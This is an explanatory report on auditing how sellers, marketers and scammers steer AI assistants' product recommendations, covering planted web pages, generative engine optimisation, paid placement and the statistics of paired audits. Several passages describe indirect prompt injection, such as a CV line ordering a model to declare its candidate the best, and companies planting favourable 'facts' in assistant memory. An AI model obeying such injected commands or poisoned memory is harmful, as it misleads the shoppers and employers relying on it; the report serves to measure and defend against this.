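# Auditing how easily outside parties can steer AI product and service recommendations

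## How assistants choose what to recommend, and where outsiders can influence them

AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, AI features inside search engines, and shopping agents) answer requests for products and services. Product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations, according to a 2025 measurement by Chatterji and colleagues cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). Many outside parties (anyone other than the user and the company that provides the assistant) would like to change the answers, including sellers, marketers, advertisers and scammers. They can publish web pages, write reviews or pay for placement. Auditors try to measure whether these efforts work, how large the effect is and which source produced it.

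The points where outsiders can influence a recommendation depend on how the assistant puts its answer together. Providers do not publish the full design, but their help pages and the research literature give a reasonably clear outline.

### From the question to the answer

When a shopper asks "which robot vacuum should I buy?", the model already associates certain brands with robot vacuums from its training text, before it runs any search. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists answers the model generates before considering new search results among the inputs to ChatGPT's product selection. Outsiders can influence this stage only by publishing text that a later model trains on, which is slow and hard to target. It may also do little to win recommendations, because a model can recognise a product without suggesting it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez,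 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a test of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them but brought them up in only 3.32% of general queries such as "what should I use?"

The assistant may answer from training alone. Martinez reports that in a set of Swiss queries run by Schulte and colleagues, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. A page published the week before could not have influenced those answers.

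If the assistant does search, it rarely sends the shopper's own words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send more specific ones after seeing the first results. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar process, "query fan-out," in which a question about a lawn full of weeds can set off parallel searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The vacuum question might likewise split into searches on pet hair, price and particular models. Outsiders can guess these queries and prepare pages to match them.

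Outsiders can influence recommendations more directly through an assistant's stored memory. ChatGPT can use saved facts about the user when it rewrites a query, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it can search for vegan ones. A company that adds a favourable "fact" to that memory influences later answers without publishing anything new. Microsoft found 31 companies attempting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

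The search then returns pages, and this is the step where the most people can influence what the assistant reads. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) sorted the results of 225 Chinese-language product searches, ten pages each, by who controls publication. Editorial pages, such as licensed media and brands' own sites, need an institution behind them. Commercial pages are open only to sellers, who fill in a fixed product form. User-generated pages (forums, question-and-answer sites, blog platforms) accept free text from any account holder. User-generated pages made up 23.2% of all results but 52.4% of first-place results. Luo and Chen call these shares lower bounds because they counted sites they could not classify as commercial pages. Other languages and search engines may well give different shares.

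ChatGPT receives prices and product descriptions from merchants and other providers as structured data rather than web pages. Shopify's catalogue is included automatically, and other sellers can apply to send a direct feed. Google says its own merchant feeds can help products appear in AI answers. ChatGPT may also summarise reviews from public websites, but OpenAI does not verify those reviews or the accompanying ratings.

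The model reads only part of the available material, because the system first ranks it and cuts it to fit. Martinez singles out an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues with 252,000 trials on six language models. In it, which source an answer cited first depended most on how closely the text matched the question and how near the top of the supplied material it appeared. Sellers can try to improve the match through wording. Position depends heavily on search ranking, which sellers have tried to influence for as long as search engines have existed.

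Finally the model writes its answer and the interface displays some sources, but a page the model read can affect a recommendation without being cited. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat the answer, the displayed sources and any other source data as separate layers, because these differ between products and between a product's website and its API (the programming access that companies sell to developers). OpenAI's API returns both the pages the search found and the citations attached to the answer, whereas Google's Gemini API returns the sources used in the answer but not all the pages retrieved.

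### Persuasion, hidden instructions and payment

Most of what outsiders do at these entry points is ordinary persuasion, meaning text that gives reasons, good or bad, to prefer a product. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named this practice generative engine optimisation and ran a first test of it. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries, and rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways. They measured a page's share of the answer by word count, with more weight for words near the top. The best rewrite, which added quotations, raised that share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or about 41% in relative terms.

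Marketers have since turned "up to 40%" into a general promise of visibility in ChatGPT. Martinez objects that the experiment gave the page directly to the model, so it doesn't show whether a search would have found it. Changes that help a page once the model has it can even make a search less likely to find it. In SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test by Kim and colleagues that includes the search step, rewriting the body text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and about 6% less likely to be cited.

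Writers define GEO differently. Aggarwal and colleagues treat it as a neutral craft, the successor to search engine optimisation, while Luo and Chen use the term for coordinated campaigns of fake content. For an audit, it is more useful to define GEO broadly as writing or placing web content, honest or not, so that assistants mention, cite or recommend something, and to check honesty separately.

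*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for commands that an attacker places in material a model is likely to retrieve. These attacks can work because the model receives both the user's request and the retrieved pages as text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and content to read. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to assess a job candidate whose CV contains a line ordering the model to declare that candidate the best. A shop listing can contain the same kind of line, and human visitors may never see it.

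An injected command is easier to condemn than a slanted review because it gives no reason to buy anything. It is probably also easier to filter out, since a fake review written like a real one contains no command to detect.

In paid placement, advertisers pay the provider. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear below the answer for users of the Free and Go plans, separate systems choose them by relevance and advertisers' bids, and advertisers cannot alter the answer. Google has gone further in mixing advertisements with answers. In May 2026 it announced tests of advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, in which its Gemini model writes an "independent AI explainer" inside the advertisement, under the label "Sponsored". In October, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026)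 reported that Google was extending AI Mode advertising to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

When a company says it keeps advertisements separate from its assistant's answers, an auditor can test that claim by comparing answers given with and without the advertisement. Sellers can also pay for influence that advertising labels don't cover. For example, a seller can pay a blogger to write about its product, and the assistant will read the post as ordinary text.

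### When a changed recommendation is a fault

A good assistant should change its answer if the maker of a robot vacuum cuts the price by a third, or if a safety agency recalls the market leader. An assistant that ignored every new page would be impossible to steer, but it would also keep recommending the recalled vacuum. A shift in recommendations is therefore not in itself evidence of a defect, and auditors have to state which shifts they consider unwarranted, preferably before they collect any data.

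Martinez proposes four tests for telling fair optimisation from manipulation. A page's facts and their qualifications must remain true. Its statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. Its text must inform the reader and contain no hidden commands to the model. It must disclose its commercial intent and not invent criticism of competitors. A page has to pass all four tests, so a fluent, plausible article fails if it includes a made-up customer.

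Google's spam policy instead defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems. Since May 2026, the definition has expressly included attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses, according to Search Engine Land. Examples of spam include hidden text, paid links that lack the proper marking, and pages produced in bulk mainly to influence rankings. Whether something counts as spam often depends on its purpose, which someone looking at a finished page can only guess. Auditors who plant their own content avoid this problem because they know exactly what is false in it and why it is there.

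Many experiments use fabricated reviews, products that do not exist or commands addressed to the model, partly because nothing in such material justifies a new recommendation, so any effect beyond chance counts against the assistant. True but one-sided text is much harder to judge. A manufacturer's page is a fair source for a vacuum's battery life but a poor one for the claim that the vacuum is the best on the market. Such text may justify some change in a recommendation, but the assistant can still change it too much, as when it gives a single anonymous comment more weight than several laboratory tests. To show that a change is excessive, the auditor needs a benchmark, such as how much the same assistant changes its recommendation when an independent tester reports equally strong evidence.

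### The steering effect

The basic quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

steering effect = Pr(recommended | influence present) − Pr(recommended | influence absent)

The runs with the influence form the treatment arm, and those without it form the control arm. The question, the assistant, the settings and, as nearly as possible, the time should be the same in both. Comparing this month's answers with last month's does not isolate the effect of the influence, because other things can change between the two months. Martinez describes a website whose owners optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT to the site then rose by a factor of 5.7, but visits to the pages they had left alone also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because more people were using ChatGPT.

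In a hypothetical audit of a small vacuum brand called Tessivac, 4 of 200 answers in the control arm (2%) recommend the brand, compared with 34 of 200 (17%) when a planted page is in place. The steering effect is 15 percentage points. Saying that assistants recommend Tessivac "eight and a half times as often" is also accurate, but it doesn't show that 83% of the answers still leave the brand out.

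Assistants vary their answers to identical requests, so chance accounts for some of any difference. If all the answers are independent, the standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 200) ≈ 0.028

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far, about 5.6 pp, on either side. The effect then plausibly lies between 9.4 and 20.6 pp.

Answers to the same question resemble one another, so treating them as independent is optimistic. Martinez warns that counting every generation as a separate observation understates the uncertainty. Suppose each arm used its own 20 questions, asked ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as under independence, and the interval would widen to about 10.7 percentage points on either side. Tessivac's gain would still exceed this margin, but a gain of 8 points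 would not. Adding more questions would narrow the interval far more than repeating the same ones more often.

The meaning of the 15 pp effect also depends on the control arm. If the control arm omits the planted page, the effect includes the loss of any text that the page displaced from the limited amount the model reads. If a neutral page of similar length replaces it, the comparison isolates the effect of the promotional content. Either way, the figure combines how often the search returned the page with how often the answer then followed it. These two rates are worth reporting separately when the auditor can see the search results.

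### What an audit can count

An audit can measure outcomes other than "recommended", and the choice of outcome can change the headline result. The table adds more invented counts to the Tessivac example, each out of 200 answers.

| Outcome | What counts | Control | Planted page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The name appears anywhere, even in a warning | 10 | 60 | 25 pp |
| Recommended | The answer puts the product forward as one to buy | 4 | 34 | 15 pp |
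| Ranked first | The product is the top or only pick | 1 | 13 | 6 pp |
| Cited | The planted page is among the displayed sources | 0 | 70 | 35 pp |
| Bought | Someone completes a purchase | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A marketing agency could advertise the 35 and a provider could point to the 6, and both would be accurate. Citation is the weakest guide to steering, since an assistant may cite Tessivac's page for a warranty term while recommending a competitor. In this design, the control rate for citations is also always zero because the page does not exist in the control condition.

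Purchases matter most to sellers and shoppers, but researchers know least about them. Martinez found very few studies that observe clicks or sales, and none in the survey showed a stable effect on them over time and across platforms. A person who reads a bad recommendation can still look elsewhere before buying, but a shopping agent with permission to pay removes that step by buying the product it chooses.

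## Paired tests and search-engine audits: the designs that came first

Researchers could isolate one influence on a hidden decision long before AI assistants existed. Most of their methods come from the study of racial discrimination in hiring and housing. Researchers began sending employers test applicants matched in everything except race, because comparing the careers of Black and White workers with similar records doesn't settle whether employers discriminate. Employers see things about applicants that a researcher's data leave out.

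Early paired tests of hiring used real people as applicants. Researchers matched a Black tester with a White one on height, weight, dialect and dress, trained them together and sent both to interviews. Critics pointed out that two people always differ in other ways too, and that testers know what the study is about, which may affect their behavior even if they don't intend it to. Testers are also expensive, so a study might use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could produce the whole result.

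Correspondence tests avoid most of these problems by sending written applications instead of people. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented CVs. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker CVs. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one CV a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American name.

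The random draw supports a causal claim. Across the experiment, the same CV sometimes went out under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so experience, schooling and layout were the same on average in both groups, and only the names differed systematically. The researchers didn't need to know how employers read CVs or list everything that might matter to them.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, CVs with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. With 2,435 CVs in each group, the simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. The gap remained statistically significant when they allowed for correlation between callbacks from the same employer. Repeated answers to one shopping question can be correlated in the same way.

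Their count by advertisement illustrates how a single comparison can mislead. Employers called nobody back for 83% of the advertisements, favoured the White names for 8.4% and favoured the African-American names for 3.5%. Someone who tested one employer would most likely have seen no difference, and could have seen one opposite to the overall pattern. Comparing one pair of screenshots from an AI assistant is no more reliable.

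Randomisation doesn't show what the varied attribute signals, however, since a name may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing callbacks with the education of mothers who gave their children those names, and found little relationship. They measured invitations to interview rather than job offers or wages, much as an assistant audit usually measures recommendations rather than purchases.

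### Five ways to audit a platform

Computer rankings had already given people reason to want audits. American Airlines launched the reservation system SABRE in 1960, and travel agents came to use it to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's staff picked ranking criteria that favored the airline's own flights after noticing that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when it wasn't the best one. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system to give its flights this advantage. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

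Few platforms face such an order, so Sandvig and colleagues looked for ways to study one from outside. They described five types of audit.

| Type | What the auditor does | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's code | The rules as written | Behaviour also depends on the data |
| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects their results with permission | What real users encounter | Cannot isolate causes; memory is unreliable |
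| Scraping | Sends many automated requests and saves the responses | Patterns across many queries | No randomised attribute, so causes stay uncertain |
| Sock puppets | Runs fake accounts that differ in a chosen attribute | The effect of that attribute | Puts false data into the platform; legal risk |
| Crowdsourcing | Pays or recruits people to make set requests | The same, with human testers | Cost |

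Even a code audit, seemingly the most direct method, can leave it unclear how a system works. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. Reading an AI assistant's code would probably help even less, since a language model's preferences among vacuum brands aren't written down as rules. Disclosure also helps spammers, which is why Reddit kept one part secret.

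Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing the most promising of the five designs, largely for legal reasons. They read the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2014 to mean that using a program to make requests against a website's terms could be a crime, but that a person paid to type the same requests probably wasn't committing one. Sock puppets are at least as good scientifically, because the auditor controls each account's whole history.

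Algorithm audits usually produce narrower findings than the hiring studies did. Bertrand and Mullainathan studied how common discrimination was among employers in general. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, so a finding about ChatGPT doesn't extend to Gemini without a separate test.

Auditors who use fake accounts deceive the platform, just as the hiring researchers deceived employers. Researchers accept such deception only when the question is important enough. In 2001, a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants letters that falsely reported food poisoning, and two dozen owners sued. An auditor who publishes fake product pages has a similar problem, and real shoppers may also find the pages.

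### A control account to measure noise

Two people who type the same words into Google can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. The search index may have changed between the two requests, two data centres may hold slightly different copies of it, or Google may be testing a new ranking on some users. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) had to remove these effects before they could measure how much Google and Bing tailored results to the person. The study extends a 2013 conference paper and uses data from late 2012 and early 2013.

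The researchers sent each query from all accounts at the same time, to the same data centre and usually from neighbouring internet addresses. They used the ordinary web page because earlier work had found that search APIs sometimes returned different results from it. They found that one search could affect the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters from a Boston address brought up shops in Hawaii. On Google this effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between queries.

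Some noise remained, and to measure it they ran one account twice. If two accounts with the same settings and history search at the same time and get different results, the difference must be noise. Hannák and colleagues called its size the noise floor and subtracted it:

personalisation = Pr(user's result ≠ control's result) − Pr(control's result ≠ duplicate control's result)

To apply this to real people, they paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches through a proxy server. As each search passed through, the server also ran it from two fresh accounts. After subtracting the noise, they attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalisation. Results near the top of the page differed less than those lower down.

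These figures don't show what caused the personalisation, because the volunteers differed from one another in many ways. To isolate the causes, the researchers used sock puppets. In the test of gender, for example, they created one male account, one female, one "other" and a duplicate female account as the control. Each ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in made a difference beyond noise, while gender, age, browser and search history did not.

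Searching simultaneously mattered because results differed about as much from one day to the next as between US states. The researchers measured the overlap between two pages of results with the Jaccard index, the number of results that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. Two identical lists score 1, and two lists of ten that share nine results score 9/11, or about 0.82. Two identically configured browsers searching Google at the same time averaged 0.998. Accounts in different US states averaged 0.91, as if one result had been swapped in half of the comparisons. The same account searching on consecutive days also averaged about 0.9. If the researchers had searched from Boston on Monday and from California on Tuesday, they could not have separated the effect of location from the effect of a day passing.

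The negative findings are weaker than the positive ones. Thirty days of scripted browsing is a poor substitute for a real person's years with a Google account, and Hannák and colleagues acknowledged that longer experiments might find more. They also found that nine of the 22 machines they rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia got British results, apparently because Google had placed their IP addresses in the wrong country. Auditors who run assistants from rented servers should check the location the assistant uses for the shopper.

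Real accounts avoid the problem of thin histories. For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) recruited 187 people in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and had them install a browser extension. The extension ran each search at the same time in a standard window, with the person's usual cookies, and in an incognito window without them, and collected 15,337 such pairs. Both windows shared the person's location and the state of Google's index, so neither could explain a difference between the results. But two windows alone cannot show how much of that difference is noise, which Hannák used a duplicate account to measure.

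### Bias in the inputs and bias from ranking

A search for a product may return mostly praise because the ranking favours praise, or because most of what people have written is praise. To separate these explanations, an auditor needs to see the material both before and after ranking. In 2015, researchers could do this on Twitter by collecting both the stream of tweets containing a search term and the "top" results that users saw.

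Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, did this for 25 political queries over a week with two US presidential primary debates. They collected more than 8.2 million tweets as input and saved the top 20 results every ten minutes. They scored each tweet by the estimated leaning of its author, from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic), and defined three quantities:

- Input bias is the plain average score of all tweets matching the query, or what a user would see on average if shown matching tweets at random.
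- Output bias is a weighted average of the displayed results that counts the top ones most. With five results, the weights are about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%.
- Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

For the query "Bernie Sanders", the output bias was 0.71, strongly Democratic. Most of that (0.55) came from the input, which reflected who was tweeting about Sanders, and only 0.16 came from the ranking. For queries about the Republican candidates, the input leaned slightly Democratic on average (0.07), but ranking moved it by −0.18. Users therefore saw results leaning Republican (−0.11), a reversal that an audit of the results page alone would have missed.

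When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets purely by number of retweets, they found much the same ranking bias. For Jeb Bush it was −0.46, against −0.40 under Twitter's own ranking. Popularity explained much of the shift, so "ranking bias" in this sense doesn't imply that anyone at Twitter favoured a party. Outsiders who want to promote a candidate or a product can try to increase its popularity.

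The scores are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. The method correctly identified the leaning of about 86% of ordinary users who had stated their politics. An author's leaning matched the content of strongly partisan tweets fairly well but was a poor guide to the content of mild ones. If the errors differ between popular and unpopular tweets, some of the measured ranking bias could come from the scoring.

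Google doesn't offer outsiders the equivalent of Twitter's full stream, so Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, worked from the results page. They scored each website by how registered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter shared it, then compared the plain average for a page with an average that gave the top results more weight. They found little evidence that Google put people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable results. Results lower on the page leaned further left than those at the top, so the weighted average was to the right of the plain one. This comparison measures how Google ordered the results it displayed, but not how it chose them from everything on the web, which may be the larger influence.

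### Amazon's own brands

A company that ranks products in search results may also sell some of them. Amazon took about 40% of online purchases in the United States in 2021, according to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021). In a written reply to congressional investigators, Amazon had said that its ranking did not consider whether a product was an Amazon private label.

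*Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021), by the technology news organisation The Markup, reported that Amazon placed its house brands and products exclusive to the site above competitors with higher ratings and more reviews. Amazon did not visibly mark these listings as sponsored. The Markup collected search results and examined only the grid that Amazon's source code labelled "search results", excluding areas strictly for advertising. Whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive was enough to predict, in seven out of ten cases, whether it would come first.

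The seven-out-of-ten figure measures prediction, so it doesn't tell us the steering effect, which is how far a given kettle would rise if it became an Amazon brand and nothing else about it changed. Comparing ratings and reviews addresses two rival explanations, but Amazon's products might also sell faster, cost less or arrive sooner. A ranking based on those qualities would favour them even if it didn't use the brand. The Markup could not swap the brands on Amazon's listings the way Bertrand and Mullainathan swapped the names on their CVs. Later experimenters got round this by building test shops where they could randomise the listings.

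The finding was still strong evidence against the simple account Amazon gave in its reply to Congress. Two years later, the US Federal Trade Commission said in an antitrust complaint that Amazon ranked its own products first, according to *Amazon's Advantage*, The Markup's collection of its reporting on the company.

### What carries over to assistants

The paired request works almost unchanged for AI assistants. An auditor can ask an assistant the same question twice at the same moment, with one declared difference, so that a change of model or search index affects both requests alike. Hannák and Robertson varied the user and left the web alone, but an audit of planted content has to hold the user fixed and vary the web. This is harder because once a page about Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) is on the live web, every account can find it, and the auditor cannot hide it from a control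 account.

One solution is to save the pages that a search returned and give the model two versions, with and without the planted text. Both arms can then run at the same time. Another is to prepare pages for, say, 40 invented products, publish a randomly chosen 20, and use the other 20 as controls during the same weeks. The random choice matters for the same reason as the random names on the CVs, because the auditor might otherwise publish the pages for products that an assistant was already more likely to recommend.

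The duplicate control also applies to assistants, but one duplicate is no longer enough. In 2012, Google returned almost identical pages to identical browsers, so any larger difference stood out. Assistants often change their recommendations between identical requests, which a 2026 audit of ChatGPT and Google measured in detail. An auditor therefore has to repeat the request many times in each arm and compare how often a product appears. Carry-over also lasts longer, because waiting eleven minutes does not clear a preference that an assistant has saved in its memory. Each run therefore needs a new conversation with memory switched off, or a fresh account.

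Search audits can compare two ranked lists position by position because each position holds one link, and a program can check whether two links are the same. This method mostly doesn't carry over to AI recommendations. An assistant might write that Tessivac is fine for a small flat but that two rivals clean carpets better, so the product it mentions first is the one it recommends least. The next run might name only one product, or put five in a table without preferring any.

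Someone, or another model, therefore has to read each answer and decide whether it recommends Tessivac, and will make some errors. Suppose the reader misses 10% of real recommendations and wrongly counts 5% of the other answers as recommendations, in both arms. The measured effect is then the true one multiplied by 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, so a true effect of 15 points shows up as about 12.8. That is tolerable, but the problem is worse if the reader knows which answers came from the arm with the planted page, because the error rates may then differ between arms and create an apparent effect where there is none. Paired tests had the same problem when testers knew the purpose of the study. Hiding the arm from the reader largely removes it.

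Subtracting input bias from output bias also becomes less exact. An auditor can compare the share of retrieved pages that recommend Tessivac with the share of answers that do. If 3 of 10 pages and 60% of answers recommend it, the model has added to the bias in its sources. But the answer blends several pages with what the model learned in training, so the auditor cannot trace the gap to a particular page the way a ranking can be traced to its items. If the provider reveals the list of pages that the assistant's search returns, auditors can still compare that list position by position, using the old search-engine measures to show whether a planted page reached the model and how high it ranked.

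## Asking the same shopping question repeatedly: a 2026 audit of ChatGPT and Google

AI assistants vary far more between identical requests than Google's results did when Hannák and colleagues tested them in 2012. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how much shopping advice from ChatGPT and Google varies across repeats of the same question. This variation is the noise floor for any audit of planted pages.

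### 117 questions, three times each

To find questions that real people had typed, the researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, and found 2,528 requests for commercial advice. For the audit they kept 117 about physical products, leaving out questions that were very specific or tied to a place. The typical question was eight words long. They sent each question exactly as typed, including misspellings.

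The researchers asked every question three times each on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, through the API of each, and on Google Search, where they recorded the AI Overview (the AI-written summary that appears with some search results). Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced a response. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google Search, where the researchers could recover an AI Overview for only 134 of 351 searches. The AI Overview figures therefore describe a selected group of questions, perhaps ones that are easier to answer consistently.

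Each request to the two chatbot websites came from a fresh browser with no login, no earlier conversation and a residential internet address in the Netherlands. This excludes the effects of the assistant's memory and also of personalisation, which auditors would have to study with sock puppets or real accounts. Repeats of a question were typically about two hours apart. The matching API request followed the website request within 0.3 seconds, so the web had practically no time to change between them.

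The researchers chose gpt-5.6-luna and gemini-3.5-flash-lite for the APIs as the closest match to what logged-out visitors were getting. Gemini's website showed the same model name, but ChatGPT's website showed none. When asked, ChatGPT said it was gpt-5.6-luna, which the researchers could not verify.

### How much the recommendations changed

The researchers used the Jaccard index again, this time to compare the products recommended in two answers. If one answer recommends vacuums A, B, C and D and the next recommends A, B and E, the answers share two of five products, so the overlap is 0.4.

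| September 2026, websites only | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overlap between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Equivalent for two lists of five: products in common | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Answers stating a first-person preference | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers calling some product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Questions whose three answers disagreed on first-person wording | 21% | 15% | 5% |

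(The five-product equivalents are a conversion of the overlaps, not something the researchers counted. The last three rows cover only answers that recommended a product or brand.)

Asking ChatGPT the same question again changed the list of products about as much as asking Google's AI Overviews instead.

These overlaps are lower bounds, because the researchers didn't merge different names for the same product. Suppose two answers recommend the same three phones, but one lists "Apple iPhone 14" and the other "iPhone 14". The researchers would count two shared products out of four, an overlap of 0.5 instead of 1.

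*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) counted brands instead of products. In March 2026 it put Swiss-German questions to four assistants up to ten times within a day, and found average brand overlaps of 0.48 for consumer electronics, 0.46 for telecommunications and 0.33 for sporting goods. ChatGPT averaged 0.44, slightly above Gemini's 0.41. ChatGPT's much lower score in the September audit may partly reflect switching between product models of the same brand, or between names for the same model, though the questions and the assistants' versions also differed.

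*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) did merge the names. It collected 60,000 responses from the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity in July 2026, asking each of 200 questions 50 times per assistant and country. The overlaps were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.57. However, only a fifth of the questions were about products, and subjective questions got less stable answers than objective ones. "What is the best phone?" is fairly subjective. The true overlap for shopping questions is probably between 0.2 and 0.6, but the studies differ in too many ways to narrow that range.

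In the same data, two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. Among pairs of answers that contained exactly the same items, 8% still put a different one first. An auditor who counts how often Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) comes first therefore needs to measure the noise in that outcome separately.

Most of this variation appears immediately. Schulte and colleagues found that brand overlap between consecutive days, at 0.45 to 0.59, was no lower than overlap within one day, but on Google in 2012, waiting a day made a clear difference. Auditors still have to run both arms over the same period because a test of planted pages can last weeks.

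ChatGPT also worded its advice much more personally. When asked which phone had the best camera, ChatGPT called the iPhone 17 Pro Max "my pick right now", while the AI Overview called a different phone "widely rated" as the best. If an auditor counts only explicit endorsements as recommendations, ChatGPT will seem to recommend far more than Gemini does, and the same question may produce an endorsement on one run and a neutral list on the next.

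A language model classified most of these answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared its labels with human labels using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.88 for the set of recommended products and 0.78 for first-person preference, but only 0.08 for whether an answer was an unranked list. They did not analyse the last category.

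### What an API test can tell us about the website

Many experiments use APIs because APIs let the researcher fix the model and its settings. Shoppers use the website or app, so it matters whether the API behaves the same way. The September audit compared the sources each displayed, counting domains (such as techradar.com) rather than exact pages.

| Average overlap of displayed domains | ChatGPT | Gemini |
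|---|---|---|
| Website, question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Website and API, asked together | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The 12.0% looks damning, but it doesn't mean much until we compare it with the noise floor. ChatGPT's website shares only 26.0% of its domains with itself. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues suggest a way to make this comparison, which they used for differences between assistants:

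penalty = average of the two self-overlaps − overlap between the two systems

A penalty of zero means that switching systems changes the results no more than asking the same system again. The penalty for switching between the website and the API is (26.0 + 37.9) / 2 − 12.0, or about 20 percentage points, for ChatGPT and about 22 for Gemini. The website and the API therefore differ by considerably more than chance.

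The APIs and websites also display different sources. Gemini's API was 29.1 points more likely than its website to display Reddit and 44.4 points more likely to display YouTube, so a researcher who planted a Reddit comment and tested it through the API could easily overestimate its effect on people who use the website. For ChatGPT, manufacturers' sites such as asus.com appeared more often through the API, and technology magazines more often on the website.

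The audit does not show why the API and the website cite different sources. The model settings may differ as well as the search. The audit also compared only the sources, not the products recommended. Two answers can recommend the same phone based on different reviews, so the recommendations may agree more than the sources do. Still, we can't assume that a result from the API holds on the website until someone repeats the test there.

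The API is still useful for finding out whether a planted page reached the model. ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per search, and the answer cited about three of them. An auditor who uses only the website sees only the cited pages. It would make sense to use the API to study how a page influences answers and the website to measure how large that effect is for shoppers.

### One answer before, one answer after

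Suppose a marketer asks ChatGPT for a good robot vacuum and the answer doesn't mention Tessivac. The marketer publishes a page, asks again the next week, and this time the answer includes Tessivac. The page appears to have worked, and screenshots of the change would be persuasive in a sales presentation.

Suppose ChatGPT recommends Tessivac in 20% of its answers and the page does nothing. The chance that Tessivac is absent from the first answer and present in the second is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If the page instead raises the rate to 30%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The marketer is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to see this change when the page works as when it doesn't. A marketer who tries ten unrelated questions has an 83% chance of seeing the change at least once even if the page does nothing.

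Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven or eight runs per question for monitoring a brand. That is enough to distinguish a brand that appears often from one that rarely appears, but far too few to detect a typical steering effect. Eight answers to one question leave a margin of error of about 28 percentage points around a rate of 20%. Eight runs also do not reliably identify the product that most often comes first. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified it when it led by 40 or more percentage points, but only about half the time when it led by 10 points or less. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found that many apparent differences in rankings of cited websites were also small enough to be random variation.

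### How many answers an audit needs

Say an auditor wants to detect a rise in Tessivac's recommendation rate from 20% to 30%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the audit would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If all the answers are independent, the number needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

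The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller effects require many more answers to detect. A rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 answers per arm.

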